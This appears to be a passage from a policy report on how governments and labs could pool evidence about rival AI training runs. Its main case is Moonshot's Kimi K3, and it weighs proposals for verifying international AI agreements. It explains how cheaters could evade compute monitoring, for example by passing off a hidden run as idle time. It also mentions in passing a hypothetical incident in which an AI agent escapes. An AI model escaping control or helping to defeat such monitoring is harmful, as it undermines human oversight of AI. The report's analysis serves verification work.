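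The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and K3 launched on July 16. If pre-training took a month and post-training followed, Moonshot had little or no time to use Fable's answers in pre-training, though it could have used them in post-training. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models for much longer, but that would be a different allegation.

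Anthropic's server logs partly support the accusation. The company attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, but that count isn't limited to Fable and may include weeks after K3 was finished. The White House may also have relied on Anthropic for its own claim, in which case the two are one source. At about 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 23 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 30 trillion in the example. Even if the accusation is entirely true, Moonshot still needed a large cluster, and where it got the chips remains an open question.

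Outsiders can test part of Moonshot's explanation. The company says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. Because the architecture is public, another lab could train small models with and without the new features and compare them. But in its launch post, Moonshot AI credits the gain to these features "together with refined training and data recipes". According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company described how it collected its training data but didn't release the data. If answers distilled from Claude helped, their effect would come through that data, which nobody else can reproduce. A successful test of the architecture would therefore show that Moonshot's engineers had done good work, but it wouldn't rule out that K3 was also trained on Claude's answers.

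Moonshot openly used one form of distillation. According to genaiassembling, it trained nine "teacher" models of its own, covering three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. This is ordinary practice, and it doesn't show whether the teachers were trained on Claude's outputs.

Benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 91.2 to Fable 5's 88.0 on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, but 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without tools. A pure copy probably wouldn't beat the original, but a developer can distill a model and then improve the result with reinforcement learning.

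### Which accounts fit together, and what would separate them

Most of the claims about hardware could be true at once. Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 on Alibaba's chips, used Blackwells for experiments and post-training, and served the finished model on H20s. Apart from Alibaba's dispute over the type of chip, the July accounts of the hardware contradict each other only on which chips did most of the computing for K3. Bloomberg's sources say it was Alibaba's cluster, while The Information's say it was Blackwells.

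A Bloomberg report gives some support to the claim that Moonshot had Blackwells of some kind. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had a channel for getting them through Southeast Asia, separate from the Alibaba deal. Thailand fits that description. This source seems to be closer to Moonshot than to Washington, so the claim may be independent of Kratsios's. The person didn't say whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips. Much of the legal question depends on this, because US rules barred buying them, while people generally considered renting legal at the time. The Information's two Chinese firms could conceivably be part of the same channel if their data centers are abroad, but Tom's Hardware says the chips also got past China's import controls.

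Moonshot probably had access to both Hopper and Blackwell chips. Which type did most of the computing for K3 is still an open question, but several kinds of evidence could help answer it.

The simplest disclosure would be the number of training tokens and chip-hours. In the 30-trillion-token example, the run takes about 15 million chip-hours on H200s but only 6 million on Blackwells. If Moonshot disclosed both numbers, they would suggest which generation it used, though a company that wanted to hide its Blackwells could report the hours expected for H200s.

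Records from other companies would be harder to adjust. Alibaba's job logs would show whether its 20,000 chips spent weeks on a single task before July. Nvidia's sales records could show who bought GB300s for data centers in Thailand, and the operators' contracts and payments might show who used the chips.

Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing may produce evidence without an investigation. Z.ai and MiniMax both disclosed their computing costs when they listed. Moonshot's prospectus could show how much the company paid for computing before K3's release and perhaps how much of that went to Alibaba. In the example, renting H200s for pre-training at $2 an hour would cost about $30 million. The prospectus might not name the chips, though.

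Several tools that Moonshot published from its training system could also contain clues. They include code that makes K3's attention layers run fast on particular chips. Engineers usually optimize for the hardware they have, so code written for Hopper or Blackwell would be modest evidence of what Moonshot used. K3's 4-bit weights are a weaker clue. Blackwells, unlike Hoppers, can calculate directly in that format, but Moonshot says it chose the format for "broad hardware compatibility", and many of its customers own Blackwells. A developer with banned chips would also have good reason to remove such traces before publishing.

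The most useful evidence about the distillation claim would be Anthropic's logs for Fable alone, with dates and the reasons for linking the accounts to Moonshot. An independent auditor could examine the logs without exposing other customers' data. But to show that Moonshot trained on the answers, investigators would need the company's training data or a witness who had worked with it.

### The Commerce Department's investigation

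In July 2026, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security told The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced American chips. According to Li, the government's inquiry also covers the use of Fable's outputs. An administration official said discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. Singh explains in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that companies on that list generally can't get advanced American technology, including Nvidia's best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened financial sanctions. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

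The investigation does not confirm the White House's claim about K3's chips, which Stan still described as an accusation in November. If the bureau's inquiry moves as slowly as the one into Megaspeed, Moonshot will publish its prospectus long before the government publishes its conclusions.

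## National and industry bodies that pool the evidence

Alibaba's job logs, Nvidia's sales records, Anthropic's server logs and American intelligence on data centers in Thailand could together show much of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, but no one is publicly known to hold all of them. Many organizations follow rivals' AI, but each sees only part of the evidence, and the law limits what most of them can collect and whom they can tell.

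| Body | Evidence that others lack | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Agents' reports, intercepted messages, secret satellite images | Some conclusions, rarely with the evidence |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | License files, sellers' records | Rules, penalties, a few totals |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Private benchmarks, early access to some models | Test scores and methods |
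| AI labs | Server logs, their own training records | Figures they choose to release |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' reports of threats | General guidance |
| Epoch AI | Large datasets built from public sources | Data, methods and revisions |
| SemiAnalysis | Industry contacts | Headline figures, with more for subscribers |

### Intelligence agencies and the assessments Congress wants

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and is the president's main intelligence adviser. The agencies have far more money than anyone else in this field. The administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But their job is to study foreign threats, so they can spy on DeepSeek but have little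 authority to study OpenAI. Comparing China and the United States requires information about both. The agencies share their work with cleared officials and close allies. They correct mistakes, as they did with their estimate of Soviet missiles in 1961, but that corrected estimate stayed secret for decades.

At least one law in force requires an assessment of foreign AI. The defense act for fiscal 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on where adversaries' AI is heading (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The act gives the committee no staff or budget and requires it to meet only quarterly. The committee was supposed to be set up by April 1, 2026, but three months later no public information showed whether it had been. Basumallik and colleagues worry that senior officials will delegate the work to subordinates,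 who will write a report just to satisfy Congress.

Congress also gave $10 million in fiscal 2026 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). This is probably why CAISI gives the gap in months.

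The most detailed request is in a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026). It would require officials to report the training compute of the most important Chinese models in FLOP, along with the number format. They would also have to describe the clusters, say how developers got the chips, and estimate how many tokens each model generates worldwide. For the five Chinese organizations with the most compute, they would count the chips by type. The bill doesn't require a range or a method for the training compute figure, so a single official number could look much more certain than it was.

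FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that backs the House version, correctly argues that policymakers now decide on export controls without adequate information. But the House version would put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the report, according to Congress Docket's *Report on artificial intelligence power of china*. Commerce runs the export controls, so it would be evaluating its own work. The Senate version is slightly better because it involves the State Department.

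The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill, which the Senate Intelligence Committee approved 14–3 in May, would give intelligence agencies a role in export decisions. The Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and Congress a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. In its report, the committee also asks that each assessment cover how the agencies would check that the buyer kept to the license's conditions, which would give them a reason to follow chips after delivery. The committee says it knows of no formal mechanism that does this today. But if the requirement applied to every license, including routine sales to allies, analysts might copy old assessments instead of investigating.

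### The Commerce Department

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require licenses and demand records from exporters. The act keeps license applications confidential but lets congressional committees see them, which allowed the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish totals for Nvidia's H200. BIS can also pass information to prosecutors and intelligence agencies. Its record on public estimates is poor. The Commerce Department didn't explain what it had counted in its figure of 200,000 Huawei chips, so outsiders still can't tell whether the estimate was too low or measured something narrower.

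CAISI, also part of the US Commerce Department, cannot compel developers to cooperate. It tests American models by agreement with their developers and can download open-weight Chinese models. Because it publishes which benchmarks it uses and how much each one counts, critics could show how those choices affected the gap it found between DeepSeek and American models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

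In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Under its charter, it is to review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At its first meeting it created committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It is focusing on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Pooling evidence about rivals' training runs is not its job, and press accounts of its work don't mention estimating foreign compute.

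The task force has a 120-day term, which would end in mid-February 2027, and no new legal powers. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. The Senate bill would state that the DNI has no power to issue subpoenas, so even a longer-lived Force would depend on other agencies to compel a lab to answer.

Evidence from criminal cases goes to a separate Justice Department task force, which the department announced in November to coordinate investigations involving AI. The task force includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could notice, for example, that two prosecutors were pursuing the same chip smugglers.

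### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no statutory power to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. It shares work with CAISI, as it did on Kimi K3, and publishes mainly on what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, rather than on how much compute their developers used.

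China's Ministry of State Security collects foreign intelligence, but no public evidence shows how much attention it gives to American training runs. Beijing's access to information from its own developers is better documented. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to explain the sources and size of their training data if regulators ask. The Cyberspace Administration of China can therefore demand something close to the token count, which outsiders can't check for DeepSeek or Moonshot. The rules don't cover models that companies use only internally, and they require officials to protect trade secrets.

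China's public statistics cover the whole country. The National Data Administration has published a total for AI compute, and a research institute under the industry ministry publishes comparisons with other countries, but neither gives outsiders a usable figure for a single lab. The Senate's China bill would ask American officials to analyze what Beijing makes developers disclose, which suggests that Congress doesn't think it has a good account of those disclosures.

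### Labs and open-source groups

The American companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a nonprofit industry body, so it has no legal powers and relies on information from its members. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That could include details of accounts that a Chinese developer uses for distillation, but the forum doesn't publish estimates of rivals' compute. IFP suggests using such bodies to bring back the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training.

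Labs and the government could also exchange more information. The Senate committee has repeatedly heard that nobody properly engages AI companies about foreign spying. Its bill would start a three-year pilot at the National Security Agency (NSA) to share intelligence with frontier developers. The accompanying report would have the FBI and the national counterintelligence center collect information that companies volunteer, including evidence of distillation. The committee also favors faster security clearances for leading AI researchers, or one-time briefings on secret material. With that access, a lab's engineers could tell analysts whether an intercepted document made technical sense.

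Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis have no official mandate. Nobody has to answer their questions, but they can share their findings with anyone, including the Chinese government. Epoch has the better public record because it explains its calculations and revises them. For instance, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales and moved back the opening date of two buildings at Abilene. SemiAnalysis sells detailed data to subscribers. It corrected people who misreported its figure of 50,000 Hopper chips as 50,000 H100s, but it didn't publish the count behind it.

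Epoch also does paid work for companies it studies. OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have disclosed this sooner. That doesn't show that its compute estimates are biased, but government agencies that rely on them should check the important ones themselves.

Congress could also make Epoch's work harder. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would enforce limits on satellite companies with government contracts selling the public images that could harm national security. If officials counted images of large data centers among these, outside analysts would lose their best way to check official claims about those sites.

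### What the Institute for Progress proposes

In August 2026 IFP proposed a single organization for studying Chinese technology. CIA, NSA and FBI staff would work in one place, with the same leadership, computer systems and access rights. Analysts covering Chinese technology at those agencies, in military intelligence and at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, would see all the raw intercepts and agents' reports on the subject. The agencies would also hire AI specialists from the private sector on contract. The White House would order all this in a classified memorandum.

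The best argument for giving analysts access to raw reports is that it helps them catch circular reporting. Two reports of a secret cluster count as only one if both came from the same official, but an analyst who reads only two agencies' polished summaries may not be able to tell that they share a source. Outside specialists could also help trace claims to their source. Someone who knew DeepSeek's technical report would have recognized the "2.788M H800 GPU hours" in Nvidia's records as a phrase from the report's abstract.

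IFP also wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget but only about 0.1% of what the administration requested for national intelligence. According to IFP, the America First Policy Institute has recommended a similar budget of $50 million to $100 million. IFP considers autonomy more important than size. Under its proposal, CAISI would report directly to a senior official and place staff inside the labs, where they could see major research projects and internal deployment.

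The money looks well spent, since CAISI's current tests cover only a few models in a few fields. But IFP also wants CAISI to advise on export controls and sign research contracts with the companies it monitors. CAISI's staff would then depend on the labs' goodwill, and their estimates would inform the policies of their own employer, the Commerce Department. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by letting CAISI publish its test results without approval from the rest of the department.

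### Four difficulties

A classified fusion center like IFP's is one way to pool evidence. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could also pool more of it, or Congress could give the job to a public statistical office like the Census Bureau. Each design has different problems with sources, politics, competition law and suppliers who gain from the answer.

**Protecting sources.** A fusion center would hold the most sensitive evidence, and wider access makes a leak more likely. If each analyst independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 analysts and 63% with 1,000. In 2023 the FBI arrested a National Guard technician with broad access to secret networks who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. A Chinese engineer exposed as a source by such a leak could be imprisoned or executed. The center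 could reduce the risk by giving every source a permanent code number, so analysts could see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it was.

An industry body would risk less, though labs would still worry that rivals could learn how they detect distillation. A statistical office wouldn't need secret sources, but it couldn't see inside Chinese labs.

Both kinds of government body are exposed to political pressure. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council after its analysts contradicted the White House about Venezuela. Her office said she was fighting politicization. Three months later Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, which he called rigged without giving evidence.

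Clayton's two roles create a similar problem. As head of the task force, he is supposed to ensure that America keeps its lead in AI, while the agencies he oversees have to judge whether America is ahead. Industry also had influence with the president. As of October, Trump's advisers on AI included Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

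A statistical office resists political pressure better because it publishes its methods, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if someone changes the numbers. The Senate bill would give secret estimates some protection by writing the intelligence agencies' analytic standards into law, but outsiders couldn't check whether analysts had followed them. An industry body is more independent of the president, though its members could suppress results they disliked.

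American labs can probably share technical evidence about attacks fairly safely, but exchanging their own costs or plans for new capacity could break antitrust law. Combining the companies' figures doesn't necessarily remove that risk. In 2023, US officials withdrew a safe harbor for health-care surveys that lawyers in other industries had also used as a guide. It had required data at least three months old from at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of the result. Epoch's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI had 28% and Google DeepMind 26%, so a survey of their compute would have failed the old test.

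Even legal protection for sharing cyber threat information is uncertain. A 2015 law set up voluntary sharing of this information with the government and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged it with each other. The law expired in January 2026, and Congress was still considering renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

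Companies can give figures to a government body without showing them to one another, but they may fear that it will use the figures against them. The FTC's chairman is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, and his agency enforces antitrust law. The Census Bureau is better suited to this, because the law forbids it to use a company's answers for regulation or enforcement. That restriction also means it couldn't tell BIS which buyer looked suspicious.

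An industry body is the least able to correct for suppliers of evidence who gain from a particular conclusion. American labs all benefit if Washington believes that distillation explains Chinese success, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A fusion center could compare their logs with intercepts, but only if it demanded the logs themselves instead of summaries. A statistical office could penalize false answers and compare sellers' reports with buyers', which would make it much riskier for Nvidia to invent a flattering number.

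The three designs could share the work. The Frontier Model Forum is the natural place to match suspicious accounts. Of the three, only a fusion center could learn much about China's final training runs. A statistical office should count chips. If Nvidia had to report its sales by model and buyer, analysts wouldn't need to infer the number of chips from an assumed price, and most of the chips in Epoch's "other" category would have a known first owner.

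Such a survey would need explicit backing from Congress. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration tried to use an emergency procedure to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, a court halted the survey, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

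## International bodies that could pool the evidence

Congress could make Nvidia report its sales to an American statistical office, but it couldn't make Huawei do so, and Beijing would have little reason to trust the results. An international body would have to convince governments that distrust each other. Secret evidence is unlikely to persuade them, because a government that hasn't seen it can dismiss it as fabricated. The body needs evidence that all its members can check, even if the best-informed member has stronger evidence of its own. Two nuclear organizations in Vienna have dealt with this problem for decades in different ways.

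### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to build them. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect if that much goes missing.

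This system works poorly against a country that leaves things out of its declaration. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material without noticing a secret weapons program, part of which was at the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency made more use of intelligence from member states, and from 1997 countries could sign a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

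North Korea was an early test of pooled evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's own samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium, and in 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of what looked like a hidden waste site. The two kinds of evidence supported each other, and board members could examine both. But when the agency demanded access, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

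Disputes at the International Atomic Energy Agency go to its 35-country board, which can find a country in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. An AI body that used the same procedure would mainly exist to monitor the United States and China, and each could veto any Security Council penalty against itself.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons work, while a separate commission under the diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. American and British agencies told them where to search. Blix later said these tips had led inspectors to find anything in only three cases, and never weapons of mass destruction.

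The United States also gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency concluded after about a month that they were forged. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. On March 7, 2003, the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

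The inspectors did their job well, partly because the documents contained names and dates they could check. Inspectors can use a member state's intelligence to decide where to look, but an international body shouldn't count it as a finding until they have looked. It also shouldn't treat agreement among several governments as confirmation, because they may share a source, as they did with Curveball. Even good inspections can't restrain a powerful member that has already made up its mind.

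### The nuclear test-ban organization

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Its preparatory organization still runs a network of about 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Every member can get the raw data and the organization's analysis.

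The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization estimates the time, location and strength of an event, but its members decide for themselves whether it was a nuclear test, so its staff don't have to accuse anyone. Governments can also run the same data through their own software, so they don't have to trust the staff's analysis. The organization's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

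A host country can still interfere with the monitoring stations on its territory. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data, and a Russian official said that sending it was voluntary. But every member could see that data was missing and draw its own conclusions.

An international system for pooling evidence would be harder to set up for AI training runs than for nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a training run gives off no signal that identifies it from abroad. Most of the useful sensors would have to be inside data centers, so governments would need to accept much more intrusion before they had any data to share.

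### What the AI proposals would require

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, is an early paper on how to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs that exceed a compute limit. It sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites, customs data and financial intelligence without the other side's help, but it needs permission to inspect data centers, chip factories and developers. Chips that report their own location or activity require rules about the hardware. The paper mainly lists options, and later work tries to combine them.

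*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, treats declared and undeclared computing separately. For declared computing, a state reports the models, data and code it used, preferably through technology that keeps them confidential, and the other side checks the report. For undeclared computing, the other side has to check that known data centers have no unexplained activity and that there are no hidden ones. The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

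The paper describes six layers of checks, which could come from:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each of the six layers, once fully developed, could in theory verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. In practice, several may fail at once. A state that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and a state that hides an entire data center avoids every sensor in the declared ones. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and other open-source information only as supplements to the six layers.

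Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the 10²⁴ limit and Kimi K3 perhaps 19 times. Groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in monitored facilities.

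At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cluster size limit makes sense for the ban. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in three weeks, so many runs that need approval could take place on unmonitored clusters.

A technical body would do the checking, under an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Each country could also verify the other's compliance independently, much as members of the test-ban system draw their own conclusions. The proposal is weaker on disputes, because if the two founding members accuse each other, the council has no majority to decide the matter. That leaves pressure from outside the council, and the proposal lists sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting a project. Disrupting an American or Chinese project comes close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and his coauthors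 expect without any agreement.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about enforcement. If a monitoring tool could also shut down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. They also note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, which would have helped the IAEA's case against North Korea. Work from 2026, such as the studies of small and underwater data centers described earlier, focuses on finding undeclared sites.

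### Matching declarations with intelligence

Under any of these schemes, analysts would compare several records that different people keep for different reasons.

| Question | Record to check | Compare it with | Innocent explanation for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the country have? | Owners' declarations | Manufacturers' registry of chips sold | Resold or broken chips |
| Are they where the owner says? | List of sites | Inspectors' counts, cameras | Chips in transit or storage |
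| What did they compute? | Log of each chip's work | Power readings, repeated samples of the work | Idle time, faults |
| Has anyone hidden other chips? | None | Intelligence, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | A false tip |

The third row involves what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A site that declares 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 35% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 800,000 chip-hours, or 3.7% of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time to rule out a hidden run of that size. Meta said only that more than 90% of its time on Llama 3 went to useful training. A cheater could therefore pass off a banned run as ordinary stoppages, unless power readings showed whether the chips had been idle.

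Inspectors could check the log by re-running a random sample of its entries. If 5% of the entries were false, re-running 60 would expose at least one false entry about 95% of the time, assuming that false entries fail when re-run. According to Baker's team, detecting code and data that a cheater has designed to pass such a check is an unsolved problem. Both sides would also need a data center that they trust not to leak what they run there.

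The registry in the first row would also need to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of the world's chips, it would miss at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in about three months.

National intelligence matters most for the last row, where there is nothing to compare. A government that suspected a hidden site could give the inspectors its coordinates without saying how it got them. If the inspectors found undeclared chips, every member could accept the result without trusting the government that sent the tip. If they found an ordinary warehouse, the source might have lied or the chips might have been moved, so the body should keep a record of how often each government's tips are right. A government could also protect its source by pointing to something public, such as a substation far too large for the factory beside it.

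### What exists now

None of the existing international AI bodies has inspectors or can demand data. The closest to a technical organization is a network of national AI institutes, launched in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its members run joint testing exercises to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. These exercises would be useful preparation for checking claims about capability, but China isn't a founding member and the network doesn't count chips.

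Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at a summit in Britain in 2023. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report summarizes published research, so it can show governments what scientists agree on, but its writers have no more access to DeepSeek's or OpenAI's job logs than other readers of that research do.

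The United States and China have also talked directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

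In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

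It is unclear whether that meeting took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, said both sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December.

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed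 to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account, which he gave while presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements.

The incident channel also lacks important details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. China also seems to want these details settled. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists aims for November that include common definitions of serious risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government doesn't report them.

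Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The US government relies mostly on voluntary reports and state laws, so it might learn of an incident too late to warn China.

Even a good channel would carry little evidence about training runs. A report that an AI agent had escaped would show that a model existed and some of what it could do, but not how much compute it took to train. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be more useful here, because governments running the same tests would at least disagree less about what a released model can do.

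### The case against an inspection regime

The American and Chinese governments are reluctant to give an outside body power over their AI industries. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. Supporters can answer that states have accepted inspections before when they got something in return. The United States and China both let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian nuclear sites.

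Baker and colleagues suggest that China could gain if the United States were able to verify how a buyer used American chips, because it could then replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules. This is a good argument in principle, but Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The RAND paper also argues that a frightening accident could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. That may be true, but building monitoring equipment would take longer than a crisis lasts.

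Military sites would be harder to inspect. Governments would want to exempt them, but an exempt site is the obvious place to hide a cluster. Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors would spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used an earlier UN inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraq's military communications. Still, from 2011 to 2020 the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data center without seeing what the chips compute, although the number itself might be secret.

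Surprise inspections may be less useful than they sound. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand them almost anywhere, while allowing the host to cover sensitive equipment. No member has ever demanded one. A government that did would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and retaliation whatever they found. An AI body would probably do better with random visits, which imply no accusation.

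AI developers would worry most about losing trade secrets. A device that reads the data passing between chips could also be used to steal a model, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that avoids this by limiting the speed of a cluster's outside connections. A group of 128 chips could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

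The technology is also immature. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think that researchers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years, but that most methods need years of research.

They reply that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras now. This is convincing for the number and location of declared chips, but much less so for undeclared chips or for what chips compute, which a camera can't record. A first agreement could therefore reasonably start with exchanging chip counts and letting inspectors check them, and leave limits on training runs until both sides had tested the equipment to enforce them.
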